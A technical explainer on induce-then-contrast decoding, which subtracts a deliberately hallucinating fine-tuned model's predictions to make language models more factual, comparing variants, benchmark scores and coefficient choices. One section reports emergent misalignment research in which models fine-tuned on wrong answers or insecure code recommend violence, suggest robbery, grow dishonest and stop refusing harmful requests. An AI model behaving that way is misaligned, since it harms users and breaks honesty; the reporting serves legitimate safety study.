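They asked for a biography of Vasily Chuikov, whose birth year Llama2-7B-Chat gets wrong with greedy decoding. ICD corrected the year and kept the chat model's opening, "Of course!" The reversed contrast produced a story about a boy from "the small Russian village of Chukotka" whose talent for mathematics earned him the nickname "Professor". The grammar is sound and the details are invented. (Chukotka is a region in Russia's far north-east.)

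This is only one example, but it also shows a change in style. The reversed text has no "Of course!" and no dates in brackets, and it reads like the start of a magazine profile. Normal ICD pushes the output away from this style too, so reading a few dozen reversed outputs is a quick way to see what else the subtraction will affect.

A second check is to run both models over true, well-written text and compare their log-probabilities token by token. The differences should be small on grammar and common words, and large mainly on names, dates and numbers. If the hallucinating model gives much lower probabilities everywhere, it has become worse at predicting text in general, and the subtraction will raise some tokens' scores for reasons unrelated to truth.

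A multiple-choice quiz can be a misleading test of whether the model has learned to hallucinate. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on wrong answers. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions in its own words, but when they listed the options and asked for a letter, it still put more probability on the true one. Judged by the quiz, the training would appear to have failed. ICD uses the probabilities of the answer's own words, so the test should measure those.

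### What else changes when a model learns falsehoods

Training a model on false statements can affect much more than its factual accuracy. In the extreme case, which researchers call emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves badly on unrelated prompts. The first known example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to recommend violence after training on insecure code.

False answers can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set caused broad misbehaviour, while matching sets of correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The team traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal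 activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less.

Some of that advice was dangerous, unlike most of the answers in HaluEval. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested training on harmless errors in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, graded by how wrong they were. In one set of trivia answers, the mildest error places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the worst places it in the Gulf of Mexico. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Internal measures of dishonesty and overconfidence also rose. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests even after training on the mildest errors.

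This would favour HaluEval's plausible answers over biographies with every fact changed. Wang and colleagues, however, found that subtle errors caused slightly more misbehaviour than obvious ones. Their scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because it counts absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, one of which consisted of hallucinations. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and toxicity, and expressed each change as a share of the room left to get worse. For example, a rise in deception from 50% to 70% of answers counts as 0.4. The hallucination data caused an average change of 0.31. Averaged across all the datasets,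 the change ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be a problem for ICD. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had little effect on this model because only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention. They also trained the feed-forward parts of every layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues' recipe trains only attention projections. On this model, that recipe would leave the other 48 layers unchanged and might not induce much hallucination.

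Fluency can also decline. The share of coherent answers fell for all eight models, by 26.5 percentage points on average for Qwen3-8B. A drop that large would undermine ICD's assumption that the hallucinating model still writes normally.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, are less worried. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehaviour appeared late in training, so stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. But insecure code may be a weak trigger. It caused less misbehaviour than false advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and the other two teams found clear effects in models of seven or eight billion parameters.

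Schreiber and Goldstein trained for about 40 updates. Zhang and colleagues used about 200 in their TruthfulQA recipe, which may be more than is safe by this standard. But stopping earlier could weaken ICD. Its gains were much smaller when the copy was trained on only 1,000 false samples, probably with far fewer updates.

None of this makes ICD's output misaligned, because subtracting the hallucinating model reverses its side effects. If the hallucinating model is overconfident, ICD will favour cautious wording, and if it never refuses, ICD will favour refusals. Some of these effects may be welcome, but they can change a factuality score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. FActScore, for instance, excludes prompts the model declines to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama2-7B-Chat answered 37.5% of the 500 biography prompts without ICD and 36.1% with it, a small difference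 of seven prompts.

Subtracting a second copy, fine-tuned on the correct answers to the same questions, would help to separate these effects, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. This copy would learn the same format and lose much the same conversational habits, but it wouldn't learn the falsehoods. If subtracting it raised the score nearly as much as subtracting the hallucinating model, most of the gain would have little to do with hallucination.

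## Other ways to build the hallucinating model

Fine-tuning on false data has drawbacks. Someone has to write or collect thousands of falsehoods, the fine-tuned copy may learn only the kinds of error they contain, and its style changes along with its facts. Several teams have tried to avoid these problems by building the hallucinating model differently or by adding something to the contrast. Most report better TruthfulQA scores than plain ICD, but some of the gains are less certain than they look.

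### Asking the model to lie

The simplest alternative is to use a system prompt. The same model runs twice, once normally and once with an instruction to make things up, and the program subtracts the second run's log-probabilities from the first's. This requires no false data, training or second set of weights.

It barely works on Llama2-7B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues got an MC1 of 37.87 and an MC2 of 57.77 this way, compared with 37.62 and 54.60 for greedy decoding. The MC1 gain is two questions out of 817. If both runs use the chat model, the method loses the benefit of contrasting Meta's chat and base versions, which added 4.17 points of MC1 by itself. Meta's honesty training may also make the chat model less able to produce false answers.

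A similar prompt did better on an older model. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt telling LLaMA-7B, Meta's first-generation base model, that it was a "helpful, respectful but not honest assistant" and had to fabricate information. Subtracting the prompted model's predictions raised MC1 from 23.62 to 28.02. LLaMA-7B has no honesty training to overcome, but it also wasn't trained to follow system prompts, so the prompt may have changed its predictions for reasons unrelated to lying.

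### Scattering the model's attention

Jiang and colleagues' own method, HICD, interferes with the model's attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which separately calculate how much each earlier token matters. HICD selects 30 or 70 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, depending on the task, and makes them weight every token equally. At the tenth token, each of the ten tokens so far gets a weight of 0.1. These heads can no longer pick out the relevant words, so the altered model should make more mistakes. HICD then subtracts the altered model's predictions from the original's.

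The weights stay the same, but choosing the heads takes questions with labelled right and wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly each head affects the model's loss on the right answers, I(right), and on the wrong ones, I(wrong). They then rank the heads by this score:

I(right) − s × [I(right) − I(wrong)]

They want heads that matter for right answers and not for wrong ones, but at their settings the formula favours heads that matter for wrong answers. On TruthfulQA they set s to 10, so the score simplifies to 10 × I(wrong) − 9 × I(right). Disrupting the high-scoring heads could well make the model more accurate.

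The TruthfulQA results suggest that it did. HICD combines the two models with a weight w:

(1 + w) × log p(original) − w × log p(disrupted)

On the other tasks w is positive, so HICD subtracts the disrupted model. For TruthfulQA, Jiang and colleagues set w to −6, so the score becomes 6 × log p(disrupted) − 5 × log p(original), which subtracts the original model from the disrupted one. They acknowledge that a negative weight favours the disrupted model, but still present the result as a success for contrasting with hallucinations.

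They also tried a weight of −1, which cancels the original model and leaves only the disrupted one. Although it was built to hallucinate, the disrupted model scored as more truthful than the original on this benchmark, with MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores of 23.86, 45.73 and 23.87, compared with 23.62, 41.21 and 19.33.

The table compares HICD with other training-free methods that Jiang and colleagues tried on LLaMA-7B.

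| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.62 | 41.21 | 19.33 |
| Prompt to fabricate | 28.02 | 43.55 | 22.51 |
| Uninformative tokens before the question | 28.51 | 48.85 | 25.10 |
| Switching the chosen heads off | 25.09 | 51.83 | 26.33 |
| HICD | 25.45 | 53.71 | 26.50 |

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues write that HICD beats prompting on every dataset, but prompting has the higher MC1 here. On Llama2-7B, HICD lowered MC1 from 28.51 to 23.99 and raised MC2 from 43.30 to 51.28.

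They seem to have chosen the heads using the same TruthfulQA questions they tested on, which could have inflated the scores. The effect was probably small, since heads chosen using HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of a passage, raised the average of the three scores from 28.05 to 34.90, compared with 35.14 for heads chosen using TruthfulQA.

HICD's results are more convincing on tasks that depend on a supplied text. With LLaMA-7B, it raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 77.6% to 84.2% and a measure of factual consistency in news summaries from 47.2 to 61.3. These gains are therefore mostly in faithfulness to the supplied text, not factuality.

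### Making the false answers harder to learn

Sheng and colleagues keep the fine-tuning but try to stop the copy from learning only the patterns in its training set. Their method is called Regularized Contrastive Decoding (RCD). Before a language model does anything else, it turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. RCD finds the change to these numbers that would most reduce the probability of the false answer, makes a small change in that direction, and trains the copy to give the false answer anyway. The objective is:

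min over Δθ of the average of { max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(x + r, y; θ + Δθ) }

Here x is the embedded input, y is the false answer, r is the change to the input and ε is the largest change allowed. L is the loss, −log p(y). The inner maximum finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum trains the copy to lower the loss despite that change.

An exact search for the worst change would be slow, so RCD estimates it in one step:

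r = −ε × g ÷ ‖g‖

The gradient g points in the direction that raises log p(y) fastest, so r points in the opposite direction. If g had only two entries, 3 and 4, its length would be 5, and with ε at 0.1 the entries of r would be −0.06 and −0.08. RCD then averages the loss on the original input and the loss on the changed input.

Sheng and colleagues call the changed inputs "hard negative samples" and say that training on them makes the copy's hallucinations more diverse. But both halves of the loss use the same false answer, so the changed inputs add no new falsehoods to the training. RCD may be better described as a way to prevent memorisation.

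RCD's best MC1 on TruthfulQA was 50.06, compared with 46.32 for plain ICD. The size of change that works best depends on the benchmark. The last column below gives accuracy on the Expert part of FACTOR, which has 236 questions.

| Largest change (ε) | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.06 | 74.35 | 47.98 | 69.92 |
| 0.1 | 48.10 | 70.78 | 45.82 | 71.61 |
| 1 | 40.76 | 69.31 | 41.88 | 78.81 |

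With the size that works best on FACTOR Expert, RCD scores lower than plain ICD on MC1. The paper lists 0.1 as the setting for TruthfulQA, but 0.01 is probably right, because the paper's results and a later analysis both link the 50.06 score to 0.01.

The format of the false data also affects the score. RCD got its 50.06 with HaluEval's summaries. With question-answer pairs, the format that suits plain ICD best, it scored only 43.08, about three points less than ICD. It scored 49.69 with dialogue and 47.74 with all three formats together.

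Some of RCD's lead may come from tuning. Sheng and colleagues report RCD's best result across four sets of false data and three sizes of change, but plain ICD's best result across only the four sets. They also give the hallucinating model 1.6 times the weight of the original, whereas Zhang and colleagues weighted the two equally.

When Sheng and colleagues replaced the calculated change with random noise, MC1 fell to 38.31, eight points below plain ICD. This result is also hard to explain. Random noise of the same size should disturb the model less than a change aimed at its weakest point, so the score should have stayed close to ICD's. Either the noise was larger or the results vary a lot between training runs.

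RCD also did better than ICD when the model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA. Two fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models classified 68.05% of RCD's answers as true and 79.66% as informative, compared with 62.85% and 77.65% for ICD. The combined score was 47.73 for RCD and 41.16 for ICD. Sheng and colleagues describe this score as a harmonic mean, but the harmonic mean of RCD's two figures is 73.4, so the score is more likely the share of answers that were both true and informative.

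### A mistake in the Hall of Fame example

Sheng and colleagues explain why RCD beats ICD using the question of when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The right answer is 1995 and a common wrong one is 1986, so after "19" the choice is between "9" and "8". They write that ICD fails because its hallucinating model is less confident in "9", which puts an "excessive contrast penalty" on the right answer.

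Their own formula gives the opposite result, because ICD needs the hallucinating model to have low confidence in the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "9" and the original model gives it a probability of 0.40. If the hallucinating model gives it 0.30, its score with equal weights is ln 0.40 − ln 0.30 = 0.29. If the hallucinating model gives it 0.05, the score rises to 2.08.

They get this right when they attribute RCD's success partly to the low probability its hallucinating model gives "9". If plain ICD really chose "8", its hallucinating model had probably reduced the probability of "8" even more than that of "9".

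### Training on true sentences

Guo and colleagues designed DHI, short for Diverse Hallucination Induction, to work without false data. Each training text is a true sentence, such as "Zilpo Road is accessible from U.S. Highway 60", with the position of the answer marked. The copy of the model learns the rest of the sentence normally, but training gives little or no weight to the answer. In principle, the copy could then make any mistake, not just the kinds in a prepared set of false examples.

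Their printed loss has two parts. The first sum covers every token and the second covers only the tokens of the answer:

−Σ log p(yₜ) + Σ (1 − α) log p(yₜ)

The setting α lies between 0 and 1. For a token in the answer, the two parts combine to:

−log p + (1 − α) log p = −α log p

The answer counts α times as much in the loss as the rest of the sentence. Guo and colleagues got their best results with α at 0.05. If the copy gives "60" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.035 to the loss instead of 0.69. The formula reduces the reward for a correct answer but never turns it into a penalty.

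Guo and colleagues' description of the loss doesn't match their printed formula. They write that correct tokens get a negative loss, so training teaches the copy to avoid them, and that a higher α moves it further from the truth. In the formula, a higher α moves the copy closer to the truth, and at α = 1 it trains only on true text.

The most likely explanation is a misprint. Changing (1 − α) to (1 + α) would give correct tokens a weight of −α, which fits the description. A negative weight would also explain why training collapsed when Guo and colleagues used short answers in which every token was part of the answer, since pushing probabilities down without limit can wreck a model. A small reward for correct tokens shouldn't have that effect.

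DHI also changes the attention mask, which determines the earlier tokens the model can use. During training, words after the answer can't attend to it. In "U.S. Highway 60 gives access to Zilpo Road", the copy has to predict "gives access to" without using the name of the highway. This is meant to keep the altered loss on the answer from affecting the words that follow. The mask raised MC1 by 0.7 points, or about six questions.

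The full method scored 41.9 on MC1, 72.6 on MC2 and 45.0 on MC3. Guo and colleagues present this as an improvement on ICD, which scored 40.5 on MC1 in their tests, but 41.9 is well below the 46.32 that Zhang and colleagues first reported for ICD. It is almost the same as the 41.79 that Zhang and colleagues got by subtracting Llama2-7B-Base without any fine-tuning. The training did have some effect, because MC2 is 12 points higher than in that test.

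One of the DHI ablations may be more important than the method itself. Without the altered loss, DHI still scored 40.5 on MC1 and 70.7 on MC2, compared with 37.6 and 54.6 for greedy decoding. If this version trained on the same true sentences, subtracting a copy that had learned correct answers produced about two-thirds of DHI's MC1 gain and nearly 90% of its MC2 gain. Most of the improvement would then have little to do with falsehoods. This ablation is close to a control that the original ICD experiments lacked.

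Guo and colleagues describe their data as 9,196 true sentences in one place and 10,000 hallucinated question-answer pairs in another, so it isn't certain what this version was trained on. For biographies they used false data, 3,500 texts that ChatGPT had altered. Their FActScore of 68.1, up from 63.8 for the chat model, therefore doesn't show that true data is enough.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization*, work on models that describe images and put the right and wrong answers into the same loss. They reverse direct preference optimisation, so the copy learns to prefer descriptions with invented objects to corrected ones, and they include several wrong alternatives for each right one. They calculate that, at their settings, the copy's logit for the wrong word must exceed its logit for the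 right word by more than twice the original model's margin. If the original favours the wrong word "dogs" over the right word "benches" by 1, the copy must favour it by more than 2. In a test on 500 images, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 41.4%. They didn't test their method on text alone. The "ICD" in their tables appears to be Instruction Contrastive Decoding, not induce-then-contrast decoding.

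### Adding a truthful model

The system that Yang and colleagues built, the comparator-driven framework, adds a model fine-tuned on true answers. A token's score is:

log p(original) + a × log p(truthful) − b × log p(hallucinating)

Like the expert in DExperts, the truthful model cancels out changes in style. Suppose both copies have learned to give terse answers, and each makes a terse opening word four times as likely as the original model does. Plain ICD with equal weights would lower that word's score by ln 4, or 1.39, relative to a word on which the models agree. If the truthful model is added and a equals b, the two changes cancel.

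The framework scored 50.74 on MC1, 75.96 on MC2 and 50.97 on MC3. Removing the truthful model lowered MC1 only to 48.38, while removing the hallucinating model lowered it to 39.53. The truthful model mattered more for spotting false replies in dialogues, where removing it lowered the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, from 65.77 to 54.61. Removing the hallucinating model lowered F1 to 62.05.

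Yang and colleagues also replace the single set of LoRA matrices in each copy with four sets, which they call experts. Errors in a summary differ from errors in a trivia answer, and one small set of matrices may not learn both well. A gate mixes the four sets according to the prompt, guided by 32 groups of similar training prompts. With a single set, MC1 fell to 48.82.

The same paper supports Zhang and colleagues' doubts about training the original model on factual answers. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B-Chat on them lowered its MC1 score from 37.62 to 35.02. Direct preference optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues thought might work better, raised the original score only to 37.98.

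### Adding a contrast between earlier layers

LOL, a method by Chen and colleagues, leaves the hallucinating model unchanged but also uses the predictions of an earlier layer, as DoLa does. DoLa subtracts these predictions, but Chen and colleagues argue that an earlier layer sometimes contains a correct fact that the last layer loses. LOL therefore subtracts the hallucinating model's predictions from the original model's at both the earlier layer and the last layer, then adds the results.

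LOL also repeats the last-layer contrast with an added instruction that tells both models to concentrate on the words that matter for factual accuracy. The full score is:

last-layer contrast + ω × earlier-layer contrast + ω′ × last-layer contrast with the instruction

The name is short for "Lower Layer Matters", but the best layer was fairly high up. Chen and colleagues tried eight layers between the 4th and the 30th on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and found the 24th of 32 especially useful in both models.

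LOL reached an MC1 of 49.87 on Llama2-7B-Chat. The next table separates the effects of its two additions on the newer models.

| MC1 | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ICD | 61.76 | 62.62 |
| Instruction only | 62.12 | 62.27 |
| Earlier layer only | 63.84 | 62.99 |
| Both (LOL) | 64.50 | 63.50 |

The earlier layer accounts for most of the gain on Llama 3, and on Mistral the instruction by itself did slightly worse than plain ICD. The instruction also takes more computation, because both models have to process the text a second time with a different prompt, while the earlier layer's output is already available from the normal run. Leaving out the instruction lowers MC1 by 0.5 to 0.7 points but halves the number of model runs.

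### Choosing a method

These are the scores on Llama2-7B-Chat, as each team reported them. HICD is missing because Jiang and colleagues didn't test it on this model.

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | Main difference from plain ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 37.62 | 54.60 | No contrast |
| Prompt to fabricate | 37.87 | 57.77 | No training or false data |
| DHI | 41.9 | 72.6 | True sentences with the answer marked |
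| Plain ICD | 46.32 | 69.08 | |
| LOL | 49.87 | 73.62 | Extra contrasts while generating |
| RCD | 50.06 | 74.35 | Extra calculation during training |
| Comparator-driven framework | 50.74 | 75.96 | A truthful model, more data and more LoRA matrices |

The top three methods score within 0.9 points of one another on MC1, a difference of about seven questions. Different teams have reported scores from 40.5 to 46.32 for plain ICD alone, so the order of the top three means little. Resource requirements and convenience are better reasons to choose between them.

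RCD is the simplest upgrade for anyone about to train a hallucinating model, because generation works as it does in plain ICD. The main risk is that a poor choice of ε or of false data can make RCD worse than ICD. For someone who already has a hallucinating model, the earlier-layer part of LOL is more convenient because it needs no retraining. Because RCD changes the training and LOL changes the decoding, it should be possible to combine them, though neither team tried.

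The comparator-driven framework makes most sense when a system must handle several kinds of task and both true and false answers to the same prompts are available. On TruthfulQA alone, a gain of about two points in MC1 is small for the extra computation of running a third model.

DHI would be attractive in a specialised field with plenty of reliable text and no ready-made falsehoods, but someone should first establish what loss function and training data it used. Prompting is easy to try on any model, although the result on Llama2-7B-Chat is discouraging. HICD is worth considering for summaries and reading comprehension, but it is a poor choice for factual questions because its best TruthfulQA results came from favouring the model that was supposed to be wrong.

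## Subtracting the scores and choosing the contrast coefficient

Zhang and colleagues combine the two models' probabilities for each token into a score:

F = β × log p − log p′

Here p is the token's probability under the original model, p′ is its probability under the hallucinating model, and β is the contrast coefficient. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities, and the program picks the next token from these.

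Because β multiplies the original model's log-probability, a larger β means a weaker contrast. This is easy to get backwards because many other papers put the coefficient on the subtracted model, where a larger value means a stronger contrast.

### A worked example

Suppose the two models give these probabilities for the number of times Derrick Rose has won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award. The stray token stands for any word that makes no sense as an answer.

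| Token | Original model | Hallucinating model | F at β = 2 | F at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.45 | 0.70 | −1.24 | −0.44 |
| One (correct) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.12 | −2.48 | −0.18 |
| Stray token | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | 2.30 |

At β = 2, the score for "One" is 2 × ln 0.40 − ln 0.15, or −1.833 + 1.897 = 0.064. This is higher than the score for "Two", which greedy decoding would have chosen. Softmax over these four tokens gives "One" a probability of 74% and "Two" 20%.

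At β = 1, "One" beats "Two" by a wider margin, but the stray token beats both. Splitting the score into two parts shows why:

F = (β − 1) × log p + log(p ÷ p′)

The first part raises the score of tokens that are probable under the original model. The second raises the score of tokens that are more probable under the original model than under the hallucinating one. At β = 1 the first part disappears, so the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is highest for the stray token, at 10 to 1. In this example, "One" scores higher than the stray token at any β above about 1.16. ICD's plausibility constraint can remove such stray tokens.

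Li and colleagues found the same problem in real models with a score equivalent to β = 1. In a passage about Hawaii, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of only 0.000000003, but its probability under the small model was so much lower that it got the highest score, 10.6. The second half of "unicorn" scored almost zero, lower than some bad continuations, because both models gave it a probability of about 0.99 after the first half. With β = 2, "NetMessage" would have scored about −9.1 and the end of "unicorn" about −0.01.

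### Three ways to write the score

Sheng and colleagues put the coefficient on the hallucinating model:

log p − λ × log p′

This is F divided by β, so λ = 1/β. Jiang and colleagues use a third form, as do Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, a method for models that describe images:

(1 + a) × log p − a × log p′

This is F multiplied by a, and β = (1 + a)/a. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so greedy decoding produces the same text with all three forms. Sampling can produce different text, because softmax gives a more lopsided distribution when the scores are further apart. The next table uses the probabilities from the worked example, with settings equivalent to β = 1.5.

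| Form | Setting | One | Two | Three | Stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p − λ log p′ | λ = 0.67 | 54% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| β log p − log p′ | β = 1.5 | 68% | 17% | 11% | 4% |
| (1 + a) log p − a log p′ | a = 2 | 91% | 6% | 2% | 0.3% |

Sampling would pick the stray token about once in 12 tries with the λ form and once in 300 with the a form, although the contrast is equally strong in both.

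O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose the *a* form to keep the strength of the contrast separate from the randomness of sampling. Its two weights always add up to 1, so where the models agree, the result is the original model's distribution. In the other two forms, changing the coefficient also changes how random sampling is, so anyone who samples has to readjust the temperature.

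The a form can't express every setting of β. It is identical to F at β = 2, but β = 1 would require an infinite a, and no positive a corresponds to a β below 1.

The three forms are also certain to agree only on the order of single tokens. If a benchmark applies softmax at every token and adds up the results over a whole answer, the forms can rank two answers differently. MC2 depends on the probabilities themselves, so it can change even if the ranking doesn't.

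Some papers subtract logits and others subtract log-probabilities. The choice normally makes no difference, because a token's logit is its log-probability plus a number that is the same for every token at that step, and softmax cancels this number. It does matter in *DoubtLess* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, which restores the original logits of two tokens, including the one that ends the text, after the subtraction. The paper notes that the numbers then no longer cancel for those two tokens. ICD should therefore use log-probabilities if some tokens are exempt from the subtraction.

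### When two tokens change places

Suppose the original model prefers a false token to a true one. The subtraction puts the true token ahead when

β × log(p(false) ÷ p(true)) < log(p′(false) ÷ p′(true))

The true token scores higher than the false one when β times the original model's log-ratio, ln(false-token probability ÷ true-token probability), is smaller than the hallucinating model's log-ratio. In the Derrick Rose example, the original model's log-ratio is ln(0.45 ÷ 0.40) = 0.118 and the hallucinating model's is ln(0.70 ÷ 0.15) = 1.54, so "One" scores higher than "Two" at any β below about 13.

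*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for models that answer questions about images. The rule also shows several ways ICD can fail.

If both models prefer the false token by 3 to 1, no β of 1 or more will correct the error. The hallucinating model has to prefer the false token more strongly than the original does, and much more strongly if the contrast is weak. At β = 2, its preference must exceed 9 to 1, the square of the original's. A preference of 5 to 1 would be enough at β = 1 but not at β = 2.

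**If the hallucinating model favours the truth**, the right-hand side of the condition is negative, and the subtraction makes the original model's error worse. It can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, if the original model gives the true token a probability of 0.50 and the false one 0.30, while the hallucinating model gives them 0.80 and 0.10, then at β = 2 the false token scores higher, at −0.11 compared with −1.16 for the true one.

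This can easily happen with obvious facts, which a model may still get right after training on falsehoods. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls a similar problem "obvious blindness". In the paper's example, the clues in a question point to "Bees", and both a large and a small model give that answer a high probability. Only the large model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", so this vaguer answer scores higher after the subtraction.

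In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much correct information remains in the predictions being subtracted. They tested methods that add noise to an image, hide parts of it or give a misleading instruction, using image models that answer whether an object is present. In all three cases, the model's internal activity still indicated fairly reliably whether the object was there. Information present in both runs largely cancels in the subtraction. These methods don't fine-tune a second model on falsehoods, so ICD may do better, but the same test would be worth running on a hallucinating model.

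The contrast is unreliable when the original model has no knowledge to recover. If the original gives the false token a probability of 0.90 and the true one 0.001, the contrast ranks the true token higher only if the hallucinating model gives the false token more than 900 times the probability of the true one at β = 1, or more than 810,000 times at β = 2. If the original instead spreads its probability evenly over ten possible birth years, the contrast will pick one, but mostly according to which years the hallucinating model gives low probability.

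O'Brien and Lewis suggest a similar limit for ordinary contrastive decoding. It helped on school-level word problems but did little on MATH, a much harder set, where their largest model's score fell from 10.6% to 10.3%. They suspect the contrast can only amplify skills the larger model already has.

For the subtraction to help, the hallucinating model has to concentrate its probability on wrong tokens. If it gives every token the same probability, the subtraction lowers every score equally and has no effect. *PruneCD* (2025) reports nearly this problem in DoLa. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, and DoLa's early-layer predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model.

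### The settings researchers have used

Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 on TruthfulQA, following DoLa, and to 2 on biographies, after preliminary experiments. They don't publish results for other values. They also switch off the plausibility constraint on TruthfulQA. Doing this in the worked example would produce the stray token, but the multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to generate text.

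Sheng and colleagues published a scan of λ from 1.0 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA for RCD, their variant of ICD. They chose 1.6, which is equivalent to β = 0.625. Above that, MC2 and MC3 could still rise slightly, but MC1 started to fall. They take this as a sign that too strong a penalty suppresses some correct tokens. The scan used the benchmark itself, so 1.6 may partly suit its questions.

When β is below 1, the first part of the score, (β − 1) × log p, is higher for tokens that are less probable under the original model. At β = 0.625, a token to which both models give 0.9 scores 0.04, while one to which both give 0.01 scores 1.73. Among tokens on which the models agree, the least probable scores highest unless the plausibility constraint removes it. Copying λ = 1.6 from a multiple-choice test into a system that writes text is therefore risky.

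Published coefficients are easier to compare when converted to the same scale.

| Experiment | Published setting | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|
| RCD, TruthfulQA | λ = 1.6 | 0.625 |
| ICD, TruthfulQA | β = 1 | 1 |
| DExperts without its expert, toxicity | a = 2 | 1.5 |
| ICD, biographies | β = 2 | 2 |
| O'Brien and Lewis, reasoning | a = 0.5 | 3 |

The two TruthfulQA settings have the strongest contrasts in the table. The other settings all have a β above 1, which leaves some weight on the original model's own predictions.

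O'Brien and Lewis tested several contrast strengths on generated text. They subtracted the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from those of each of four larger LLaMA models and measured the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Original model | No contrast | β = 5 | β = 3 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
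| LLaMA-30B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

Every model did worse at β = 2 than at β = 3, and the largest did worse at β = 2 than with no contrast at all. The table shows that a coefficient that looks moderate can be too strong, and that the best value can differ between models of the same family. The best setting for arithmetic with a small subtracted model may not be the best for facts with a hallucinating one. At β = 3, subtracting the small model slightly lowered scores on two tests of factual recall.

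### Direction matters more than strength

The coefficient only scales the contrast, so if the subtraction favours the false token, strengthening the contrast worsens the error. Chen, Li and colleagues showed this in the CONCOR experiments. They asked an image model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which of five objects was in a picture, and measured how often each of four contrastive methods shifted the scores towards the true answer. They then increased a from 1 to 3, equivalent to lowering β from 2 to 1.33. Without contrast, the model was right 71.1% of the time.

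| Method | Shifts towards the truth | Accuracy at β = 2 | Accuracy at β = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A stronger contrast helped the two methods whose shifts were nearly always in the right direction and hurt the other two. One of the methods it hurt, Self-Introspective Decoding, was right about three times in four and worked well at the weaker setting, where it corrected 288 answers and spoiled 81. But its mistaken shifts were large. Someone who looked only at its accuracy at β = 2 would have expected a stronger contrast to help.

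Nobody seems to have published this measurement for ICD, but it would take little work. Someone could collect a few hundred questions, separate from the test set, each with a true answer and a common false one, and run both models once on every answer. For each question, dividing the hallucinating model's log-ratio between the two answers by the original model's gives the β at which the answers swap rank. From these values, one can count how many errors any β would correct and how many right answers it would spoil, without running the models again. The counts don't measure how well the system writes at that β, so a final check on generated text is still necessary.

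### Why subtraction might help

One way to understand the score is as a product of experts, a standard method that multiplies the probabilities from several models and rescales the result to add up to 1. With ICD, a token's final probability is proportional to

p^β ÷ p′

*Enhancing Attention with Higher-Order Attention* (2026) gives the same kind of formula for the λ form. In an ordinary product, a probability near zero from any model is enough to rule out a token. ICD instead divides by the hallucinating model's probability p′, so a p′ near zero can make the result very large. This is why ICD suppresses falsehoods to which the hallucinating model gives high probability, but also promotes stray tokens to which it gives very low probability.

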